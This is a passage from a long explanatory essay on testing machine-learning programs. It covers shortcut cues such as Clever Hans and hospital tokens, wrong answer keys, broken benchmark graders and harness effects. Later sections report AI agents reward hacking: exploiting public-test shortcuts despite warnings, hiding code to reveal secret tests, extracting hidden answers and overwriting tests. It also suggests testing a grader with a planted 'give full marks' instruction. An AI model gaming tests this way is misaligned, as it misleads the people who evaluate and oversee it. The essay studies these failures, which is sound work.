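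Oertell, Zhan and colleagues did see the same training method drift towards the likelier of two equally good options. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue mathematically that clipping provides no useful learning signal. They also report gains from random rewards in some Llama and QwQ models. Contamination of Qwen's data can't explain the gains in Llama, though it might explain those in QwQ, which the Qwen team also made. In their account, a more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce, so the training harms it less. This better explains how strong models avoid harm than why they improve.

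*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested that account on two saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of general training and one from early in a later stage with more task-focused data. Both were trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each, and tested on synthetic maths problems. When the answers came from the earlier version, that version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. The quality of the answers can't explain this difference, so something in the starting model must matter.

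Mao and colleagues emphasise the best runs, one of which took the later version from 13.5% to 80%. But that run alone contributed about 66 of the 72 points that the 16 runs gained in total. Picking it out would require checking answers against a key, which supplies the information that random rewards leave out. When the stored answers came from the later version instead, its average gain was 13.7 points and its best run reached only 57%, so the effect doesn't always depend on one lucky run.

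These explanations can all be partly right, and no experiment has yet measured how much each contributes to the original 21.4 points. Anyone who claims that a new reward teaches a model to reason should first test the starting model properly, then compare the new reward with random rewards on more than one model family.

### Comparing with people

Whether a program is "better than doctors" depends on which doctors it is compared with. The hospital's figure of 80% describes people reading X-rays on a night shift, and chest specialists without a time limit would probably catch more. A report should state who the people were, how many took part, how long they had and what they were paid. Somebody paid per X-ray earns more by rushing, and a volunteer may lose interest halfway through. The doctors also need the information they normally have, such as the patient's temperature and history, because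 otherwise the test doesn't measure how well they do their actual job.

The number of doctors matters because doctors differ in skill, and because even equally skilled doctors get different scores by chance. Suppose ten doctors each catch 80% of ill patients in the long run, and each reads X-rays from a different 100 ill patients. The best will score about 86% on average and the worst about 74%. A program that catches 83% would probably beat the average doctor but not the best one, so its builder could claim success and a sceptic could dispute it. It is safer to state in the written claim whether the program was compared with the average doctor or the best one, and to report every doctor's score.

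The test labels can also favour one side. If the doctors in the comparison helped to label the test X-rays, their scores will partly reflect agreement with their own labels. If doctors will use the program as an aid, the hospital also needs a randomised trial comparing doctors with and without it.

### When equal tuning costs too much

Even a small team can compare its method with trivial rules and logistic regression, which need only a laptop. If it can afford 20 training runs, it can give ten each to its own method and a competing one, instead of 19 to its own. Small teams often object that they can't afford to tune every competing method, and one training run of a large model may use up their whole budget.

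The team can also check its baseline against published results. If a model's developers or an independent retest report 64% and the team measures 49%, the team should find the reason for the gap before training anything. McGreivy and Hakim advise researchers who don't know the strongest baseline to ask a specialist in the field, and to state any remaining doubt. Giving both methods the same number of tries at tuning doesn't guarantee equal effort, because the team knows its own method best. The rival method's developers are good people to ask about its settings.

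If none of this is possible, the team can make a smaller claim, such as "our program beat the rival with the rival's default settings". It should publish both programs' answers to every test question, so that someone with a better-tuned rival can redo the comparison without retraining the team's program.

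## Finding out whether the program relies on the wrong cue

A program can beat every fair alternative on new cases and still be responding to something that has little to do with its task. The classic experiments on this problem involved a horse called Clever Hans. In the early 1900s his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a retired maths teacher in Berlin, showed crowds that Hans could answer questions by tapping a hoof. In an example from Poundstone's *Horse sense about AI*, Hans was told that the eighth of the month was a Tuesday and asked for the date of the following Friday, and he tapped 11 times. In 1904 a commission that included a zoo director, a vet and a circus manager reported that there was no trickery.

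The commission was right that nobody was cheating, but it had looked for the signals that animal trainers use on purpose, and it would have found none whether or not Hans could count. In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst describes a more severe test. He showed Hans numbered cards. When the questioner knew the number, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 trials. When nobody present knew it, he was right in 8% of 49. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so tiredness or the unfamiliar tent couldn't explain the failures.

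Hans was evidently getting the answers from the questioner. To find out how, Pfungst put large blinders on him and asked a question from where Hans could hear him but not see him, then stepped forward and asked it again. Hans was right in 89% of 56 trials when he could see the questioner and in 6% of 35 when he couldn't. He wore the blinders both times, so discomfort doesn't explain the difference. (Retellings sometimes merge the two experiments. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* gives 6% as the result when von Osten didn't know the answer.)

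Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they raised their heads very slightly without noticing, and he stopped. Pfungst then changed this cue and nothing else. Hans got the answer wrong when questioners suppressed the movement, and they could stop him at any number by making it deliberately.

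Von Osten had run experiments too, and they had misled him. He believed that Hans could hear his inner speech, meaning questions he thought but didn't say aloud. Hans answered wrongly in 95% of the 20 trials where von Osten believed he had blocked the sound, and correctly in all 28 where he had not blocked it. When Pfungst repeated the experiment, Hans did just as well without any inner speech. Von Osten's experiment had a comparison group and a prediction that came true, but it lacked blinding. He knew which trials Hans was supposed to get wrong, and he was presumably giving the horse the wrong cue in them.

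Von Osten's attempt to block the horse's view was no better. He preferred small blinders, and Pfungst often couldn't tell whether Hans had looked around them. Von Osten counted those doubtful trials as "not seen", which made Hans appear to be right about 53% of the time without seeing anyone. With Pfungst's larger blinders, the figure fell to 6%.

According to the podcast Skeptoid, von Osten never accepted the result. He argued that Hans could tell when a questioner didn't know the answer, and then lost respect for the questioner and stopped cooperating. That could explain the trials with the cards, but not the ones with the large blinders, in which the questioner knew the answer.

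### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When they moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to distinguish the shapes by their position rather than their appearance.

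At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The fitting procedure tends to find whichever rule is easiest to learn, whether or not it is the one the builders intended. An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data, so it contains the same cues, and a program that uses any of the three rules will pass. The tank network in the legend would have passed its test for this reason. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the new examples contain the same cues.

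Geirhos and colleagues also describe a real program that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token that staff placed in the picture, and it used how common pneumonia was at that hospital to make its predictions.

A program can get a respectable AUC from the token alone, without using any information about the lungs. Suppose the test set has 1,000 X-rays from a large hospital where 40% of the patients have pneumonia, and 1,000 from a clinic where 4% do. The program uses the token to give every patient from the large hospital the same high score and every patient from the clinic the same low score. Of the 440 ill patients, 91% come from the large hospital, and of the 1,560 healthy ones, 62% come from the clinic. If you pick one ill and one healthy patient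 at random, the ill patient has the higher score 56% of the time, and the two are tied 41% of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 0.76.

Within either place, the AUC is exactly 0.5. So the easiest way to check for this kind of shortcut is to calculate the AUC separately for each hospital, scanner and department in the existing test set. This needs no new data, but it only works for cues that somebody has recorded.

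### Take away the input that should matter

Another simple check is to remove the information the program is supposed to use and see whether it still gets the answers right. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, tried this on a popular collection of about 45,000 real and fake news articles, on which programs often score above 98%. Verma removed the text and trained a program on each article's subject label alone. It classified every test article correctly, because all the real articles were labelled "politicsNews" or "worldnews" and the fake ones had six other labels.

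Most builders would leave out the label once they knew about it, but the program could also use the name of the news agency that supplied all the real articles. That name appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and in almost none of the fakes. The dataset also contained 6,251 duplicates, and without a clean-up, 19% of the test articles had a copy in the training data. After Verma removed the labels, the agency's name and the duplicates, the program's F1 fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. F1 combines the share of fakes the program catches with the share of flagged articles that are fake, and a perfect score is 1.

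The remaining cue was the agency's whole house style. The real articles contained "said" and the names of weekdays, and the fake ones contained "video" and "featured image". Deleting the 1,000 most telling words still left an F1 of 0.926. An evaluator who removes a suspected cue and sees little change has learned that the program doesn't need that cue, but the program may be relying on another one that is no better.

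*The Illusion of Readiness (2025)*, from Microsoft Research, reports the same kind of test on six leading models and six medical benchmarks that include images. The models often answered correctly after the researchers had removed the images. Perhaps the wording of the question revealed the answer, the most common diagnosis was usually right, or the models had seen the questions in training. A high score on these questions is therefore poor evidence that a model can read a scan. But the model may still use the scan when it has one, just as a good radiologist would even if the patient's history were enough to guess the diagnosis.

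To see which part of an input a program relies on, it helps to delete the relevant and irrelevant parts separately and compare its accuracy. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, tested six programs that sort brain scans into three types of tumour and "no tumour". Almost all the tumour-free scans came from a single collection, so a program could do well by recognising the collection. Blanking out the background lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, while blanking out the brain lowered it to between 26% and 40%, where guessing would give 25%.

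So these programs mostly used the brain. They could have used the background instead, because simple classifiers that Asare trained on background features alone got 84% to 89% right. Training a classifier on the background shows whether a shortcut is available, while blanking part of the picture for a finished program shows whether that program uses it. The weakness of blanking is that a program could fail simply because a scan with a hole in it looks unlike anything in the training data.

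### Split by source, patient or object

Keeping all the data from each patient, object or source in either the training set or the test set prevents leakage. Comparing the resulting score with the score from a random split also indicates roughly how much the program gained by recognising patients, objects or sources from the training data.

Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026), in *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, took 4,160 photographs of 172 pieces of household and medical waste and recorded which piece each photograph showed. A random split put 155 of the 172 on both sides. They compared it with a split in which each piece was on one side only:

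| Program | Score, random split | Score, unseen objects | Medical photos taken for other waste (of 781, unseen objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-L, first trained on a large photo collection | 100.0% | 97.9% | 2 |
| MobileNetV3-L, trained only on the waste photos | 98.2% | 79.5% | 100 |
| Small custom network, trained only on the waste photos | 96.9% | 81.4% | 85 |

The score is the average F1 over 23 types of waste. The two versions of MobileNetV3-L are less than two points apart on the random split, so a buyer might reasonably choose the cheaper one. On unseen objects they are 18 points apart, and the weaker one would send about one medical item in eight to the wrong place.

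Only part of that drop is due to recognising old objects. There were only 5 to 10 objects of each type, so keeping some of them out of training also gave the programs less variety to learn from. The lower score is still the one that matters for a sorting plant, where the same syringe will rarely appear twice.

The evaluator also has to choose what to split the data by. Verma trained a program on news articles about some topics and tested it on others, and its F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81. Much of this fall came from the lower proportion of fake articles rather than from shortcuts. Only 12% of the new test articles were fake, compared with 46% of the old ones, so false alarms made up a larger share of the articles it flagged. With the same proportion of fake articles in both tests, the F1 was 0.94. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the proportion, fell only from 0.9995 to 0.987.

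Verma also trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on the same articles. Its F1 on the random split was 0.999, higher than the simpler program's. On the new topics its F1 was only 0.26, because it labeled nearly every article fake. The usual procedure would not have revealed this problem, because the data Verma used to choose the best version came from the old topics, and DistilBERT scored 0.9995 on it.

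By contrast, when Verma trained both programs on older articles and tested them on newer ones, they did almost as well as on the random split. Testing on later cases is generally good practice, but a split can reveal that a program relies on a cue only if the cue differs between the training and test data, and the agency's style didn't change over that period.

### Change only the suspected cue

If the evaluator suspects a particular cue, the strongest evidence comes from changing only that cue and seeing whether the answers change, as Pfungst did with the head movement. The hospital could paste the metal token into X-rays of healthy patients and count how many answers change from "healthy" to "pneumonia". Because each X-ray is compared with its own unaltered version, even a few hundred would show a sizeable effect. Pasting in a different object of the same size would show whether the program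 reacts to the token or to any disturbance.

Researchers can also test a program on inputs in which two cues point to different answers. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin in place of its fur. People see a cat, but standard image networks label it an elephant, so the networks evidently rely more on texture than on shape.

Jahan and colleagues suspected that a program might have learned to identify the peel of the malta, a citrus fruit, by poor picture quality, because all their photographs of it were small, low-resolution files. Such a program should also label other pictures as malta peel when their quality drops. The researchers compressed and shrank the test photographs, which lowered the scores of two programs by 1.3 to 2.7 points. One program never mistook a degraded picture of something else for malta peel, and the other did so four times.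 This is much stronger evidence against the suspected fault than a high test score would be, because a program with the fault would have made the mistake often.

The method works only if somebody thinks of the cue. In the rat experiment Feynman described, the experimenter tested paint, smell and the view of the laboratory before he tried the sound of the floor.

### Test at a new site

Testing a program at a new hospital changes many cues at once, including those nobody has thought of. Researchers use the term "external validation" for a test on data from elsewhere. A "distribution shift" is any difference between the cases a program was tested on and the cases it is used on.

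Asare tested the six brain-scan programs on a second dataset, which its publishers describe as coming from a hospital in Bangladesh. He first compared it with the old data, and 72% of the "new" scans turned out to be near-copies of ones in the original collection. After removing these, he had 1,675 left. Accuracy in per cent:

| Program | Ordinary test | Background blanked | Brain blanked | New dataset |
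|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 95.3 | 94.6 | 27.4 | 95.0 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 95.0 | 94.1 | 27.7 | 93.1 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 95.6 | 94.4 | 25.8 | 93.0 |
| DINOv2-L | 94.8 | 94.4 | 32.4 | 92.7 |
| Swin-V2-S | 94.5 | 93.2 | 39.9 | 86.0 |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 95.4 | 94.1 | 25.9 | 77.6 |

The ordinary test could not separate the programs, but on the new data 12 of the 15 differences between pairs were too large to put down to chance. MedSigLIP-448, which comes from a model trained on medical images, had the best score on the data used for choosing between programs, and blanking the brain reduced it to guessing, as it should. It still lost 18 points on the new data. It apparently relied on something inside the brain region, where the blanking test could not distinguish a tumour from, say, the look of a particular scanner.

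With that many near-copies, some of the other Bangladeshi scans may share a source with the training data. If so, the drops at a truly new hospital could be larger.

The waste classifiers also did worse on photographs from Dhaka, where the pretrained programs lost 15 to 22 points. None of the programs recognised a single mango peel. Jahan and colleagues suggest that the peels may look different in the two sets, but they did not test this. A poor result at a new site shows that the program isn't ready for that site, but not why. Verma's news programs had AUCs of 0.54 to 0.57, close to guessing, on short political statements. But the statements averaged 18 words and the articles 415, so the difference in length may explain some of the failure.

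*AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts Over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examines why programs that seemed to detect COVID-19 very accurately on chest X-rays did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The positive and negative training images had often come from different places, and the programs were using marks and other features of the pictures that differed between those places.

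The best-known example from everyday hospital use is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but caught only a third of the sepsis cases, and about one alert in eight was correct.

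Epic replied that the researchers had not done the tuning that a hospital needs to do before using the model. This is a reasonable objection to the figures for alerts, which depend on the threshold, but not to the AUC, which is the same at every threshold, unless tuning includes retraining the model on local patients. In 2022 Epic began advising hospitals to retrain the model, and made it depend less on whether doctors had ordered antibiotics. An antibiotic order is an excellent cue to sepsis, but a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that Epic's model did much worse when they counted only its scores from before treatment had begun, so it seems, like Hans, to have done best when the people around it already knew the answer.

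### Retrain it and look for disagreement

A builder who has no external data can still train the same program several times with different random seeds and check whether the copies agree on unusual cases. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that copies with nearly identical test scores could behave quite differently under a distribution shift. They call a training procedure underspecified when the training and test data don't determine which of several equally good rules the program will learn. For example, copies of a program that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina diverged in accuracy on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

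Verma's five copies of DistilBERT each had an AUC of 1.000 on the ordinary test. On the new topics, their AUCs averaged 0.946, with a standard deviation of 0.033. Choosing between the copies by their ordinary test score would be no better than choosing at random.

This check works even without correct answers for the new cases. When two programs disagree about an X-ray, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 12% of the X-rays from a new scanner, their error rates must add up to at least 12%, so their average error rate is at least 6%. If the same two programs disagree on only 2% of the old X-rays, the hospital has a good reason to collect diagnoses for the new ones before it relies on either program.

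Agreement between copies of a program is much weaker evidence, because copies that all learned the easiest shortcut will agree everywhere. For example, all five copies of DistilBERT called too many articles fake.

### Can an explanation replace the tests?

Builders wouldn't need all this testing if they could look inside the program and see which cues it uses. They most often try to do this with a heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to the answer. A doctor who sees the colour on the tumour will probably trust the program more.

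In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested the heat maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys everything the network has learned. Some kinds of heat map barely changed. Those maps mostly showed the edges in the picture, so they could not have revealed what the trained network relied on.

A map can pass this test and still mislead. Asare's maps changed when he randomised the weights, but on 165 scans where experts had outlined the tumour, the hottest point fell inside the outline at most 26% of the time, and less than 10% of the time for many combinations of program and method. A map that misses the outline doesn't prove by itself that the program relies on the wrong cue, because a tumour could still affect the answer through swelling around it.

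The heat maps also conflicted with the other tests. In a sample of 40 scans, three of the six programs had between 33% and 42% of their heat in the outer edge of the picture, which is mostly background. They included ViT-L/16, the best program on the new dataset, and MedSigLIP-448, the worst. Blanking the background lowered all three programs' scores very little. Swin-V2-S had 97% of its heat inside the brain, but it was one of the worst programs on the new data, where it lost more than eight points. Someone choosing by heat map would have kept it and rejected ViT-L/16.

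Méloux and colleagues (2025) extend this criticism to other methods in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a common but careless analysis appeared to detect brain activity in a dead salmon that was shown photographs of people. Méloux and colleagues argue that several popular ways of explaining neural networks can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical claim and comparing it with the one the same method gives for a random network.

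Language models can also explain their answers in words, but these explanations are no safer to rely on. *The Illusion of Readiness* reports that models gave convincing but flawed reasoning for their medical answers.

Explanations are still useful for suggesting which cues a program might rely on. A map of this kind led Dietterich's laboratory to the bubbles around its insects. The waste programs that Jahan and colleagues trained from scratch had patchy maps that often covered the background, from which the researchers conclude only that the programs may rely on background cues. Blanking or swapping the backgrounds would show whether they do. Pfungst likewise noticed the head movement by watching, then accepted it as the horse's cue once he could control the horse with it.

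### When a cue does no harm

Some builders would object that a program doesn't need to use the intended cue if the cue it does use holds wherever the program is used. Geirhos and colleagues accept part of this, since a program keeps working under a distribution shift if the features it uses are still present. For example, a camera that counts cows in a single meadow can rely on the grass. Limiting a program to the cues a person would use could also discard real information.

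I find this argument sound as far as it goes, but "wherever the program is used" is a stronger condition than it looks.

The program that read the metal token had an AUC of 0.76 across the two hospitals, and would keep that score for as long as the staff used the token. But it can't help a doctor at the large hospital work out which patients there are ill, because even a stable cue is useful only if it varies among the cases being compared.

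The cue also has to give the user information they don't already have. The horse Hans could answer sums reliably as long as the questioner knew the answer, but then the questioner had no need to ask him.

Even a useful cue can stop working when the program hasn't changed. The news agency could change its style guide, or the hospital could buy a new scanner. If the hospital keeps relying on such a cue, its claim about the program should state the condition the cue depends on ("on X-rays from our present two machines"). The hospital should also make sure a named person is told about equipment changes, and repeat the test on new cases whenever the condition no longer holds.

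## Checking the tasks, the grader and the test set-up

A grader is whatever determines whether an answer counts as correct. It can be an answer key, a set of software tests, a person or another model. Graders accept some bad work and reject some good work. For example, a program can use the right cues and give the right answer but be marked wrong because the answer key contains a mistake. The test set-up can also make a score misleading, because a program may have too little memory to finish the task or may be able to look up the solution.

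### Wrong answer keys

The doctors who labelled the hospital's 1,000 X-rays probably made some mistakes. If they marked 20 of the 900 healthy patients as ill and got everyone else right, the labels would show 120 ill patients. A perfect program would flag only the 100 who really are ill, so its measured catch rate would be 100 out of 120, or 83%, below the hospital's target of 85%. Only 2% of the labels would be wrong, but they would lower the measured catch rate by 17 percentage points because so few patients are ill.

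Answer keys written by leading experts can be much worse. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests language models, runs FrontierMath, a set of original maths problems that typically take specialists hours or days. Epoch AI once reviewed a random sample a second time and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026 it reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected set in June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set.

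The hardest part of the benchmark, Tier 4, had 50 problems, of which Epoch corrected 12 and removed 7. If all 19 faults made the grader mark right answers wrong, a program that solved every problem would have scored 62%. Some of the faults may have been milder, so the real ceiling could have been higher. On the corrected problems, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement claims 98% for the company's new model. (OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems.)

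The early reviewers presumably missed so many errors because checking one of these problems takes almost as much work as solving it. A model that can solve them makes checking easier, because reviewers can recheck the problems where its answers repeatedly differ from the answer key. But if they recheck only those problems, they will miss any mistake that the model and the key share.

### Tests that reject good work

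Programming benchmarks usually grade with software tests instead of an answer key. In SWE-bench Verified, each task comes from a real repair to an open-source project. The model reads a description of the fault and changes the code. The grader then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. The project's programmers wrote many of those tests to check their own repair, so a different repair that works just as well can fail them.

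OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three programmers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company kept 500 that seemed sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of those 500 tasks, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six programmers examined each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the 138.

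In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so the test crashed on any repair that named the function differently. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three faults.

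The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no program could pass those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and faulty tests may explain much of what looked like a limit of the models. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which would help them guess an unstated function name. Epoch AI once estimated an error rate of 5–10% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

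OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27% of the 731), while a team of programmers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34%). OpenAI summarizes the share of broken tasks as about 30%.

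Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, or about 587 tasks. Only 531 tasks are outside the 200 broken ones, so these models must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete repair passes. The programmers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

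OpenAI sells the models that these benchmarks measure, and its first audit covered only tasks that one of its own models had trouble with. An audit of such tasks can find tests that are too strict, but it can't find many tasks where models pass with bad code, so it doesn't show whether the benchmark underrates models on balance. The faults it reports are probably real, because anyone can check its public examples.

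### Graders that accept bad work

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote a checklist for benchmarks that test agents and applied it to ten popular ones. The checklist asks whether an agent needs the intended ability to do the task, and whether the grader passes an agent only if it has done the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults on the first question, and seven had faults on the second.

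τ-bench, for example, tests customer-service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The grader checks only that the agent left the bookings unchanged. An agent that does nothing at all passes every one of these tasks and scores 38%, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%.

This doesn't mean that 38 points of every agent's score are undeserved. An agent that looks up the rules and politely refuses has earned its pass. But the grader can't distinguish it from an agent that crashed. Zhu and colleagues found other faults that moved scores by similar amounts:

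| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | Agents can overwrite the tests, despite a password on the archive | 100% without doing any task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench (attacking websites) | Grader looks for a SLEEP command in a log, whether or not it ran | 32.5 points too high |
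| WebArena (using websites) | Grader ignores irrelevant text and accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer), browser tasks | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

These figures come from particular agents or from deliberate attempts to exploit the fault, so they can't be used to estimate the error in other scores. They show that one careless line in a grader can affect a score more than years of progress in the models. Passing a good test may not be enough, since a project's maintainers can still reject the code.

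### Reward hacking

A lenient grader does more harm when the program is searching for a high score, because the search keeps whatever raises the score, including lucky results, shortcuts and ways to exploit the grader. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task, and it can happen without any intent to deceive.

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They gave seven AI agents small prediction problems, each with training data and a public test set, and told them to get the best score on the public test. Each problem contained a shortcut that worked on the public test but failed on a second, hidden test set.

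In the first problem, the records come from several sources, such as customers or devices, and the value to predict depends partly on the measurements and partly on a fixed amount for each source. The same sources appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up each source's average. The hidden test has new sources, which have no averages to look up. In the second problem, the training data contains near-copies of the test records. In the third, coin flips decide the labels, so no method can beat 50% except by luck or cheating.

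Two language models judged each agent's final solution and classified it as reward hacking in 57.1% of their verdicts. The rate was 82.5% for the problem with shared sources, 72.5% for the near-copies and 16.3% for the coin flips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%, but it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. An explicit warning against such shortcuts, included in half of the runs, lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Agents often mentioned the problem in their notes. In about a third of its hacking runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned whether its method was valid but submitted the result anyway.

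"Reward hacking" covers a lot here. The judges' instructions also counted ordinary tuning that happened to overfit the public test. Looking up a source's average would even be good practice if the program were meant for existing customers, and without the warning the agents had no clear reason to think it wasn't. The 54% with the warning is therefore better evidence of disregard for instructions than the overall figure. A buyer needn't settle what the agent intended, because the hidden test exposes the useless solution either way. Among the solutions judged to be hacks, the median prediction error on the two problems with numerical targets was about 1.0 higher on the hidden test than on the public one. For the others it was 0.01 higher. (The judges saw these scores, so this doesn't independently confirm their verdicts.)

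Cheating can make a measurement almost meaningless, as METR (2026) found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR gives models programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and about a day. It then estimates the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR worked out the horizon in three ways:

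| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest estimate of the model's time horizon roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's, and the highest at nearly seven working weeks. The estimates differ so much because the horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks, and METR has few of those. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of these long tasks. Both of the higher estimates are also far longer than the tasks.

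The 11.3-hour figure counts cheating as failure, so it is the relevant one for someone who wants work done as instructed. It may well be too low as an estimate of what the model can do, since the model might have solved some of the tasks legitimately if it had found no way to cheat. Counting the exploits as successes mostly measures skill at getting past METR's grader. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on similar ones.

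METR considers none of the three robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of others on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

### Models as graders

Tests and answer keys are of little use for grading a letter or an essay. Suppose the hospital is considering a program that drafts letters to patients' family doctors. People would take a long time to read thousands of letters, so the hospital might use a language model to grade them.

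Model graders may favour programs built on their own model. Prasad and colleagues tested for this because both of their judges came from the same model families as some of the agents. Since one judge might be stricter than the other, they first measured how far the two differed on agents from other families. They then checked whether either judge was more lenient to its own family than that gap would predict. The differences were −0.8 points for the Claude judge and 2.5 for the GPT judge, and both could easily be chance. A third judge, unrelated to any of the agents, labelled 59.5% of the runs as hacking and agreed with each of the others more than 93% of the time.

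These judges had an unusually easy job because they could see the hidden test scores, which nearly reveal the answer. A grader that does well on average can still be poor on one kind of task. On the coin-flip problem, where it was harder to decide what counted as hacking, one judge reported hacking in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%. Their agreement there, corrected for chance, was only 0.52, compared with 0.87 overall.

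A grader that compares two letters might also prefer the first one, the longer one or the one in a familiar style. The hospital can test for each of these separately by swapping the order of the letters, adding a paragraph of empty politeness, or having a second model rewrite a letter without changing the facts. The grader should prefer the same letter each time. The hospital should also try a letter that contains an instruction to the grader to give full marks.

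The hospital should measure how often the grader rejects good letters and how often it accepts bad ones. Overall agreement with human graders isn't enough because, like accuracy on the X-rays, it can be high even for a grader that approves everything.

### How the set-up changes a score

A language model needs other software to take a test. This software, called a harness or scaffold, gives the model its instructions and tools and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see.

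ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and scores more for using fewer moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% in a standard harness, where it keeps only the notes it writes down, and 99.9% in a harness that also keeps its private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. In the second harness, it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none", well above its best score in the first.

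Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the other harness to measure a model together with the memory features its maker designed for it. A buyer who will use those features should care more about the second score, but should compare it with rivals' scores measured with their own memory features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site, like many others, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra got 62.7% on that harness, so the like-for-like improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still huge.

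OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI ran this test itself and wanted a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the same conclusion.

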